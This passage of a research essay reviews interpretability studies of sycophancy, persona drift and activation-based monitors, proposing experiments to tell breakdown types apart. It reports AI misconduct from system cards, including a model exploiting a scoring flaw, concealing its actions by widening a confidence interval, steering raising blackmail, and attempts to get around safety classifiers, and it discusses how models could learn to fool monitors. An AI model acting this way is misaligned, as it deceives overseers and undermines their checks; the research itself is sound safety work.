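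In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In those layers the model seems to represent only whether it is agreeing. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose partway back from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. The same pattern appeared in four other models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

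The researchers steered three models with each direction to test whether the behaviours can change separately. The table shows the average change in the targeted behaviour across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
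| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The separation was weaker on harder questions. In one test, the user asked what lies under Denver's airport and suggested a secret military base. Before steering, Qwen3 30B agreed with misinformation of this kind in about half of its answers. Steering with the sycophantic agreement vector changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others. For a test with longer conversations, the researchers built new vectors from the replies in that test. The sycophantic agreement vector made the model give in to a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

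This is good evidence that a model can flatter users or agree with them too readily without doing both. But it covers only part of what happens in the chat logs. Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the praise themselves, attached it to answers about sums and cities, and deliberately left out emotional validation. They also didn't study chatbots that claim to be waking up.

In their explanation, a single sycophancy vector still works because an average over mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture. Chen and colleagues' general vector can therefore raise or lower several kinds of sycophancy at once. The same overlap makes it a poor diagnostic tool, because a higher projection onto it could reflect praise, agreement or both.

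Such a vector can also include agreement that nobody would want to remove. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering with a sycophancy direction built from averages made a model less willing to affirm true statements, such as that the earth is round. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi and Nwadike, 2026) found that resistance to user pressure had only limited overlap with directions for truthfulness. The attention heads that mattered most in that study paid particular attention to the user's expressions of doubt. Qwen's user kept doubting its hedged answers, so similar heads might have contributed to the change in its answers, but Lu and colleagues did not look for them.

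### Facts and opinions

Agreement may divide further, into giving way on facts and giving way on opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, July 2026) compared the two. In each conversation, a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and the assistant corrected the claim or took a neutral position. The user then pushed back with one of ten stock phrases, and the researchers recorded whether the model kept its position. For each model, they kept 500 sycophantic and 500 firm replies about facts, and the same numbers about opinions.

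They trained simple classifiers on the activations from one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Classifier trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
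| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Gemma seems to use nearly the same direction for factual and opinion sycophancy, but Llama does not. The steering results also support this. In Gemma, either vector changed the rate of either kind of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59. Swapping the vectors reduced these changes to 11 and 19 points. Using the two vectors separately also reduced Llama's opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for one combined vector.

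The number of sycophancy directions therefore depends on the model. A delusional user makes both claims about the world, such as "the machine is conscious", and judgments, such as "my theory is brilliant". In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector for sycophancy about one kind of claim might miss sycophancy about the other. Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length and the wording of the pushback, but they accept that the two sets of conversations may still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy.

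### Skeptics, judges and devil's advocates

The studies above looked for sycophancy directly. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether moving a model towards a more critical character would stop it agreeing with users. They used role vectors that Lu and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, without any examples of sycophancy. Three of the roles were critical (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) and three were conformist (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator).

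Each vector came from one subtraction:

skeptic vector = average activation as a skeptic − average activation as the default assistant

Adding this vector moves the model away from its default assistant and towards the skeptic. The researchers chose this subtraction because they regarded the default as the sycophantic state. For comparison, they built a dedicated sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers and steered the model away from it.

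The test had 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user stated a view, and the model chose between an answer that matched it and one that did not. The model's score was the logarithm of the odds that it would choose the matching answer. Without steering, the average score was 1.01 for Gemma and 3.00 for Qwen, or odds of about 3 to 1 and 20 to 1. Gemma chose the matching answer about 60 per cent of the time and Qwen 84 per cent.

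| Steering | Gemma: change in score | Gemma: change in rate | Qwen: change in score | Qwen: change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the dedicated sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Towards skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Towards devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Towards judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

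On average, the three critical roles achieved 68 per cent of the dedicated vector's effect on the score in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen. The Qwen figure is less impressive when the roles are compared with random vectors added at the same strength. The random vectors' average effect was about 39 per cent as large as that of the critical roles, and their effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The skeptic and the judge were only a little more than one standard deviation beyond the random average, so some random vectors could plausibly do as well. The dedicated vector was no further ahead of its own random controls. In Gemma, the random effects had a standard deviation of 0.15, and all three critical roles were at least 2.4 standard deviations beyond the random average.

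The role vectors were all nearly orthogonal to the dedicated sycophancy vector. Their cosines with it were between −0.17 and 0.17, so less than 3 per cent of each role vector's squared length lay along it. A small component can still have a large effect, as Kelkar and colleagues point out. But in Gemma, the judge and the skeptic had slightly positive cosines with the sycophancy vector (0.09 and 0.06). That component should have made the model more sycophantic, so it can't easily explain the reduction in sycophancy. In Qwen, the corresponding cosines were negative, so the component might explain a little of the reduction.

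Moving away from the default assistant wasn't enough to reduce sycophancy in Gemma. The conformist vectors also start from the default assistant, but they changed Gemma's score by only 0.03 on average, even though a model that agrees 60 per cent of the time has room to agree more. Gemma's judge vector was closer to the peacekeeper vector (0.65) than to either of the other critical roles, as one would expect if the judge and peacekeeper vectors contain the same movement away from the assistant. Something more specific to the critical characters must have reduced sycophancy.

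Even critical roles didn't always work in the expected direction. Moving towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the best settings moved the model away from them. Kelkar and colleagues left both roles out of their averages, which makes the pattern look neater than it was. Random pushes also lowered Qwen's score, so part of the measured effect may come from generally disrupting its habit of agreeing.

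Kelkar and colleagues also steered with the assistant axis, which lowered the sycophancy score by 0.38 in Gemma and 2.41 in Qwen. The drop in Qwen was larger than any of the three critical roles produced in that model. The result is hard to interpret because the direction of the push is unclear. Under Lu and colleagues' definition, a positive push moves the model towards the assistant, so a more assistant-like Qwen would be less sycophantic. Under the subtraction that Kelkar and colleagues used for roles, the same push would move the model away from the assistant. They describe the axis only as a composite of 275 role contrasts, which fits either reading.

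The test is very different from a conversation about a delusion. When the model agrees with one philosophical view, it may be giving its own opinion, and *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* recommends checking whether it also agrees with the opposite view. The model's tone can also change without its answer changing. When a user wrote as the philosopher John Locke, Gemma began by saying it was an honour to talk to him. When steered towards the skeptic, it respectfully disagreed in its written reply but still chose the same one of the two answers.

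An early claim that critical roles preserved accuracy better than the dedicated vector did not hold up. On 16 simple questions, a keyword test had counted 9 correct answers with the dedicated vector and 14 with the judge role. When a language model reread the answers, it marked all 16 correct in both cases.

### Too much of the assistant, or too little

Moving Gemma away from the default assistant, towards a skeptic, made it less sycophantic. But in Lu and colleagues' case study, preventing Qwen from moving away from the default assistant also stopped it from pleasing the user. It's hard to see how both results could hold if sycophancy were simply a position on the assistant axis.

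Ordinary flattery may be an excess of the assistant's trained behavior, whereas the mystical confirmation of delusions may be a departure from it. Developers train assistants to be helpful and encouraging, and the GPT-4o update showed how easily that training can go too far. The roles most similar to Qwen's default include "collaborator" and "facilitator", and the most similar traits include "earnest" and "generous". None of these is a fault, but together they might make an assistant less likely to tell a user that their theory is nonsense. Qwen's existing similarity to a collaborator could also explain why Kelkar and colleagues' collaborator vector had almost no effect.

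A chatbot that says it has awakened is a different kind of character. In Gemma, "prophet" and "romantic" are among the five roles furthest towards the role-playing end of the main component, and steering models strongly away from the assistant made them write in a mystical style. One user in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality. The chatbot wrote one describing a "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed" being, and the user pasted it into new conversations, in effect instructing the chatbot to play another role.

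The two faults could also be stages of one process. An assistant overpraises a user's idea, the user replies with something grander, and that message moves the model away from its default. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely predicts a model's position, so the user's reply could explain the shift without any separate change in the model. But the Qwen conversation began with hedging, not flattery, and one user in the chat logs began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Flattery may therefore be a common start to delusional conversations without being necessary for them.

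Another possibility is that sycophancy causes the model to leave the assistant character. If a user wants an awakened machine, the most agreeable response is to take on that role. This would fit Lu and colleagues' description of Qwen's replies as sycophantic, as well as the success of capping, which would block the departure even if the pressure to agree remained.

The solution is still a hypothesis. The Gemma result comes from multiple-choice philosophy questions and the Qwen result from one conversation, and the two studies measured sycophancy in different ways. A single push towards "loving" made Claude both flatter and confirm a delusion, but nobody has measured whether it also moved Claude away from its default.

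### Projections that would tell them apart

Researchers could test the hypothesis by projecting the same replies onto several directions. Besides the assistant axis, they would need vectors for sycophantic agreement and for praise, and a role vector such as "prophet" with its component along the assistant axis removed. If flattery is an excess and mystical confirmation a departure, the readings should look like this:

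| Reply | Assistant axis | Agreement and praise | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpraising a weak business plan | Usual or higher | Higher | Usual |
| Confirming that the user has awakened the model | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Writing a mystical poem on request | Lower | Usual | Higher |

The poem is a control, because it should have the style of the second reply without the sycophancy. If the business plan lowered the projection on the axis as much as the awakening did, flattery would be a departure too. If neither changed the projection, the fall that Lu and colleagues measured probably came from the subject of the conversation.

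To control for topic, researchers could sample many replies from a model to the same message and compare those that confirm the user's theory with those that hedge. Both groups would be about AI consciousness, so a difference between them on the assistant axis would reflect how the model treated the user's belief. Measuring the projections at each token would help show whether the projection on the agreement direction rises before the one on the assistant axis falls, as it should if the model leaves its character to please the user. Llama 3.3 70B is convenient for this because Lu and colleagues have built its assistant axis and Vennemeyer and colleagues have extracted its directions for agreement and praise.

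Steering would be a further test. Capping should keep the model from confirming a delusion but do little to reduce its flattery about the business plan. Lu and colleagues note that a small change to their formula turns its lower limit into an upper limit. If a flattering reply lies beyond the assistant's usual position, an upper limit should make the reply more sober.

A ceiling wouldn't help if the default is too flattering, as it was after the GPT-4o update. An axis extracted after such an update would have the flattery built into its baseline. To detect the change, developers would have to keep the vectors and average projections from the earlier version and compare the new version against them.

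## How much one monitored number can explain

A developer could use a measurement of a model's activations to detect a breakdown, identify its kind, or guide its correction. Detection only requires that breakdowns give different readings from ordinary replies. Identification also requires that hostile, despairing and flattering replies give different readings from each other. Correction requires that changing the measured quantity also changes the behaviour. A single number can therefore detect breakdowns well even if it can't distinguish one kind from another.

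*Nautilus Compass* (2026) draws a similar distinction for monitors that read a chatbot's text instead of its activations. Some safety classifiers give each prompt one score, which doesn't show what kind of drift occurred. The paper's detector compares each prompt with stored examples and reports which one matched, so a developer can see, for instance, that an agent is repeating a mistake the user has already pointed out.

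### Four invented conversations

Suppose a model's ordinary replies average 10 on the assistant axis and 0 on vectors for hostility, despair and sycophancy. The developer sets an alarm for readings below 6 on the axis.

| What the model does | Assistant axis | Hostility | Despair | Sycophancy | Axis alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults a user who corrects it | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| Berates itself over a coding error | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 | Correct |
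| Praises a hopeless business plan | 11 | 0 | 0 | 6 | None (a miss) |
| Tells a ghost story on request | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | False alarm |

The alarm detects the hostile and despairing replies but can't distinguish them, because both have a reading of 4. Moving the threshold wouldn't help. To avoid flagging the ghost story, the developer would have to lower it to 3, and the alarm would miss both breakdowns. Catching the flattery would require a threshold above 11, and ordinary replies would then set off the alarm. A separate upper limit of 10.5 would catch the flattery, but it would be useful only if ordinary replies rarely went that high.

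An alarm that goes off when any trait reading is above 5 would sort all four conversations correctly, partly because the ghost in this story is neither angry nor miserable. If the user had asked for a monologue by a despairing ghost, the despair reading might have reached 7 and caused a false alarm. Trait vectors can help identify a behaviour, but whether that behaviour is a fault also depends on what the user asked for.

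Correcting a reply along the assistant axis can also hide remaining hostility from the monitor. With the earlier cosine of −0.4 between hostility and the axis, pushing the hostile reply from 4 back to 10 on the axis would lower its hostility reading only from 7 to 4.6. Neither alarm would then go off, although about two-thirds of the hostility would remain. Activation capping would also keep the axis alarm from going off, so a developer who used the axis for both monitoring and correction would have to take the reading before applying the cap.

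### Distance from the assistant and later harm

An experiment by Lu and colleagues provides the most direct evidence of how much the assistant axis predicts. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges with each model. The questions were unrelated to the role or to the harmful request that followed. They recorded the average projection of the model's first reply on the assistant axis, then continued each opening separately with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to make a ransomware attack succeed. This produced 1.21 million second replies per model, and a judge model labelled the harmful ones.

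When the first reply was further from the assistant, more of the 440 replies in the second turn tended to be harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explained 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. A monitor on the axis would not distinguish the angel from the demon, although the demon is more harmful.

The correlation probably understates how useful the axis would be as an alarm. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while characters far from it ranged from harmless to dangerous. An alarm for replies far from the assistant end would therefore miss few of those that lead to harm, but it would often go off for harmless characters.

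The result is harder to apply to breakdowns. The role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer. Each data point also averages 440 answers, which removes much of the chance variation, so predicting a single reply would be harder. And complying with a harmful request differs from hostility or despair. A character that refuses to help with ransomware might still berate itself for a coding error. Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection as a live measure of drift to complement tests of behaviour.

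### One number against seven

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* compares monitoring one number with monitoring several, though during fine-tuning rather than conversation. The researchers saved copies of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at every tenth step of training. They called a copy dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. They fitted each monitor on four training datasets and tested it on 468 copies (217 dangerous and 251 safe) trained on three others.

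| What the monitor used | Dangerous copies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the main axis of movement | 41 (18.9%) | 12 (4.8%) |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Movement along an evil vector | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) |
| Movement along seven trait directions | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |

The main axis here is the one along which fine-tuning moved the models most, not the assistant axis. Movement along it was a fairly good warning sign. But two fine-tuned versions of Llama had both moved about 0.49 units along it, and the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2 per cent of the time. The larger monitor could tell them apart because their readings on the seven traits differed.

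More measurements alone don't explain the improvement. Seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent of the dangerous copies, and seven directions for qualities such as formality, humour and warmth missed 36.9 per cent. The statistical method also mattered, and the best results came from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With ridge regression, which adds up weighted readings, the seven traits missed 16.6 per cent of the dangerous copies and gave false alarms for 21.1 per cent of the safe ones, arguably a worse result than the single number gave with a random forest.

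Even low error rates produce many false alarms when breakdowns are rare. Suppose the same rates applied to 100,000 conversations, of which 100 were breakdowns. The single number would detect 81 breakdowns and raise about 4,800 false alarms. The seven traits would detect 98 and raise about 2,000. Either monitor would be more useful for choosing which conversations to examine closely than for intervening automatically. The researchers recommend using their monitor similarly, as a low-compute check that triggers a full test of behaviour.

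Their monitor gave little advance warning. It raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6 per cent threshold in four of 24 dangerous training runs. In 16 runs, it raised the alarm at the first saved copy that crossed the threshold, and in the other four it did so later. It also didn't transfer reliably to other models. The random-forest version missed every dangerous copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the researchers refitted it on data from that model, it missed 16.4 per cent of them.

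### What Anthropic measures inside Claude

Anthropic already uses emotion and trait vectors to assess its own models, and it describes some of this work in system cards, which report a new model's abilities and safety tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, covers large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also covers destructive actions, attempts to hide wrongdoing, and emotion probes, which measure projections on emotion vectors. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a review of a later model's card, lists a section on emotion activations in that card too.

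Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) included analyses of the model's internals in its discussion of how reliable the safety assessment was. Anthropic also reported that the model's apparent mood in training and deployment was neutral to mildly positive. The card's "internal deployment monitoring" covers use of the model within the company, rather than the model's internals. This monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it covered.

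Neither card's table of contents lists the assistant axis, although Anthropic might still use it. In its *persona vectors* post, the company suggests showing such readings to users, so that a highly active sycophancy vector could warn them that they may not be getting a straight answer. Such a warning would be useful, but users wouldn't know whether praise or false agreement had caused it.

The Mythos Preview results also show why a single emotion score would be a poor monitor. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, compares findings from different parts of the card. When Mythos was failing at a task, its "desperate" reading rose before it exploited a flaw in the scoring and fell once it had found the shortcut. But in tests of destructive behaviour, steering with pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering with unpleasant ones made them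 rarer. A monitor that treated unpleasant emotion as the danger sign could have helped flag the exploit, but it would have been misleading about destructive actions.

Peiris suggests that the emotion vectors may be tracking situations, such as having few options left, which people often describe in emotional language. Peiris notes that a vector for paranoia and a vector for perfectionism both restrained destructive actions, although perfectionism is a personality trait. Both vectors might just make the model more careful. The mixed results don't rule out the emotional explanation, because different unpleasant emotions can have different effects. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail but steering towards "sad" reduced it.

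The card describes two episodes in which Mythos concealed what it had done. In one, it deliberately widened a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) to make its answer look less suspicious. Anthropic examined these episodes with sparse-autoencoder features and a tool that describes activations in words, but the card gives no emotion readings. Peiris proposes adding those readings. If they stayed flat while the features for concealment were active, an emotion monitor would miss this kind of misconduct. These cases involve an agent carrying out tasks, so they don't show how the probes would respond to a hostile or despairing chatbot.

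### When a probe and a reader disagree

To test a monitor, researchers need an independent measure of the behaviour, usually labels from a judge model or a person who reads the text. Activation readings don't always agree with these labels. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) projected replies onto seven trait directions and the assistant axis. Given one reply in which disagreement with the user was central and one that contained none, its sycophancy direction would rank them correctly only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

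The result can also depend on which model supplies the activations. Researchers can run a fine-tuned model's replies through the original model and record its activations, or they can record the fine-tuned model's own. The first method detects changes in the text, and the second can also detect changes in how the model processes text. When the original model processed the replies, one fine-tuned version had shifted by only 0.06 standard deviations on the assistant axis, while several others had shifted by 0.48 to 0.54. According to the paper, a claim that a model has stayed near the assistant needs to specify which model supplied the activations.

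Two measurements can disagree without either being wrong. Peiris describes an episode in which Mythos tried to prove something unprovable. Its emotion readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect final proof. Someone checking the proof would have recorded a failure, but the emotion readings didn't measure correctness.

When two results conflict, a third measure can help show which to trust. *ContextEcho* asked models to output a single command with no introduction or formatting, and a simple program checked whether they had complied. Researchers studying self-reproach could similarly use a program to count how often a model repeats an apology or insults itself. The program would miss subtle cases, but it would avoid a judge model's biases.

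Developers would also need to keep some of these measures out of training. If they penalised a model whenever a judge flagged its answer as sycophantic, it might learn to write flattery that the judge did not flag. If they also penalised its projection on the sycophancy vector, it might learn to lower that projection without becoming more honest. In either case, the measure would become less useful as a monitor.

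### A test in one open model

Researchers could compare the three accounts by producing all the breakdowns in one open model. Gemma 3 27B is a good candidate because it falls into self-reproach readily, but they would first have to build its assistant axis. They could reject its answers to provoke despair, contradict it at length to provoke hostility, and have a simulated user claim to have awakened it. Hostility might be the hardest to produce, since Gemma did not show more anger than other models when Soligo and colleagues tried to provoke negative emotions.

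The harmless controls should resemble the breakdowns. They could include a villain's speech, a sad monologue, warm but sensible support, and a sober discussion of machine consciousness. To control for topic, researchers should also compare good and bad replies to the same user message.

People and a judge model would then score the severity of each kind of breakdown without seeing the activations. They would need explicit rules, like those in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), which require extreme sycophancy to go beyond simple encouragement. An assistant counts as controlling there only if it subtly pushes the user towards actions that harm that user, not just other people. A rule this specific would help them distinguish a possessive companion from a merely affectionate one.

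The first analysis would predict severity from the assistant axis alone, then add the part of each trait vector at right angles to the axis. Researchers should measure the improvement on conversations they didn't use to fit the prediction, because extra predictors nearly always improve the fit to the original data. They should also compare the result with that from adding an equal number of random directions. To test for advance warning, they could use the activations from one turn to predict severity on the next.

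Using residuals doesn't fully solve the problem of correlated predictors, because the readings on two directions at right angles can still rise and fall together. If a model's activations varied only along the diagonal (1, 1), for example, its readings on (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be perfectly correlated. Suppose the axis alone explained 40 per cent of the variance in severity, the trait residuals alone explained 55 per cent, and both together explained 65 per cent. The axis would then add 10 points to what the traits explain, and the traits would add 25 to what the axis explains. Either could account for the remaining 30 of the 65 points, and only an intervention could show which one matters.

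Choosing the traits after seeing the results would make the separate-directions account look better than it is. If researchers tested 240 traits unrelated to severity at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 12 would appear to predict it by chance. Researchers should therefore fix a short list in advance, or choose traits using half of the conversations and test them on the other half. This matters in the fine-tuning study, where three of the seven traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction) were enough to match the full monitor's decisions on the test data, but the ranking of traits by importance hardly agreed between models (median correlation 0.04).

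The assistant axis can also be defined in different ways. Yoo and colleagues built an alternative assistant direction in Qwen by contrasting the assistant with only five roles from the far end of the axis. Its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.831. Researchers could repeat the analysis with such a direction to check that the result didn't depend on the choice of roles. They should start with a single language, because average projections on the alternative direction fell from 47.0 in the languages with the most web text to 20.3 in those with the least.

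A second analysis would train a detector on one kind of breakdown and test it on the others. If a detector trained on hostile conversations also detected despair, the two would probably share something internally. The controls would show whether the detector was only picking up emotional language. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the detector might have been trained on too few severe examples. In the fine-tuning study, a monitor fitted without any of the harmful-advice datasets still missed only 7.6 per cent of dangerous copies. The miss rate rose to 68.0 per cent when the researchers removed the extreme-sports data, the only remaining dataset that had made all four models dangerous.

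In the last part of the test, researchers would compare corrections by replaying each breakdown with capping on the assistant axis, then with a push against the residual of the matching trait vector. They would use the residual because the full trait vector would also move the model along the axis. For comparison, they would apply pushes of the same size using the wrong trait's residual and a random direction. They should test one trait at a time, since Zeng and colleagues found that trait vectors often interfere when combined. A full search for the best steering strength and layer took Zeng and colleagues around 10 hours of processor time per trait, so correcting dozens of traits would take much more work than capping one axis.

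The three accounts predict different results:

| Measurement | One shared movement | Separate directions | Shared movement plus a specific one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity predicted from the axis alone | Well | Hardly at all | Partly |
| Adding the trait residuals | Little improvement | Large improvement | Clear improvement |
| Detector tested on a new kind of breakdown | Works | Fails | Works, but misses more |
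| Capping on the axis | Stops all three kinds | Stops none | Reduces all three |
| Pushing against the matching residual | Little effect | Stops that kind | Reduces that kind |

Researchers should report these results separately for each kind of breakdown. If the axis explained 60 per cent of the variance in severity for delusions and none for despair, an average of 30 per cent would look like support for the mixed account, even though neither kind of breakdown fitted it. They should also report false alarms among the harmless controls.
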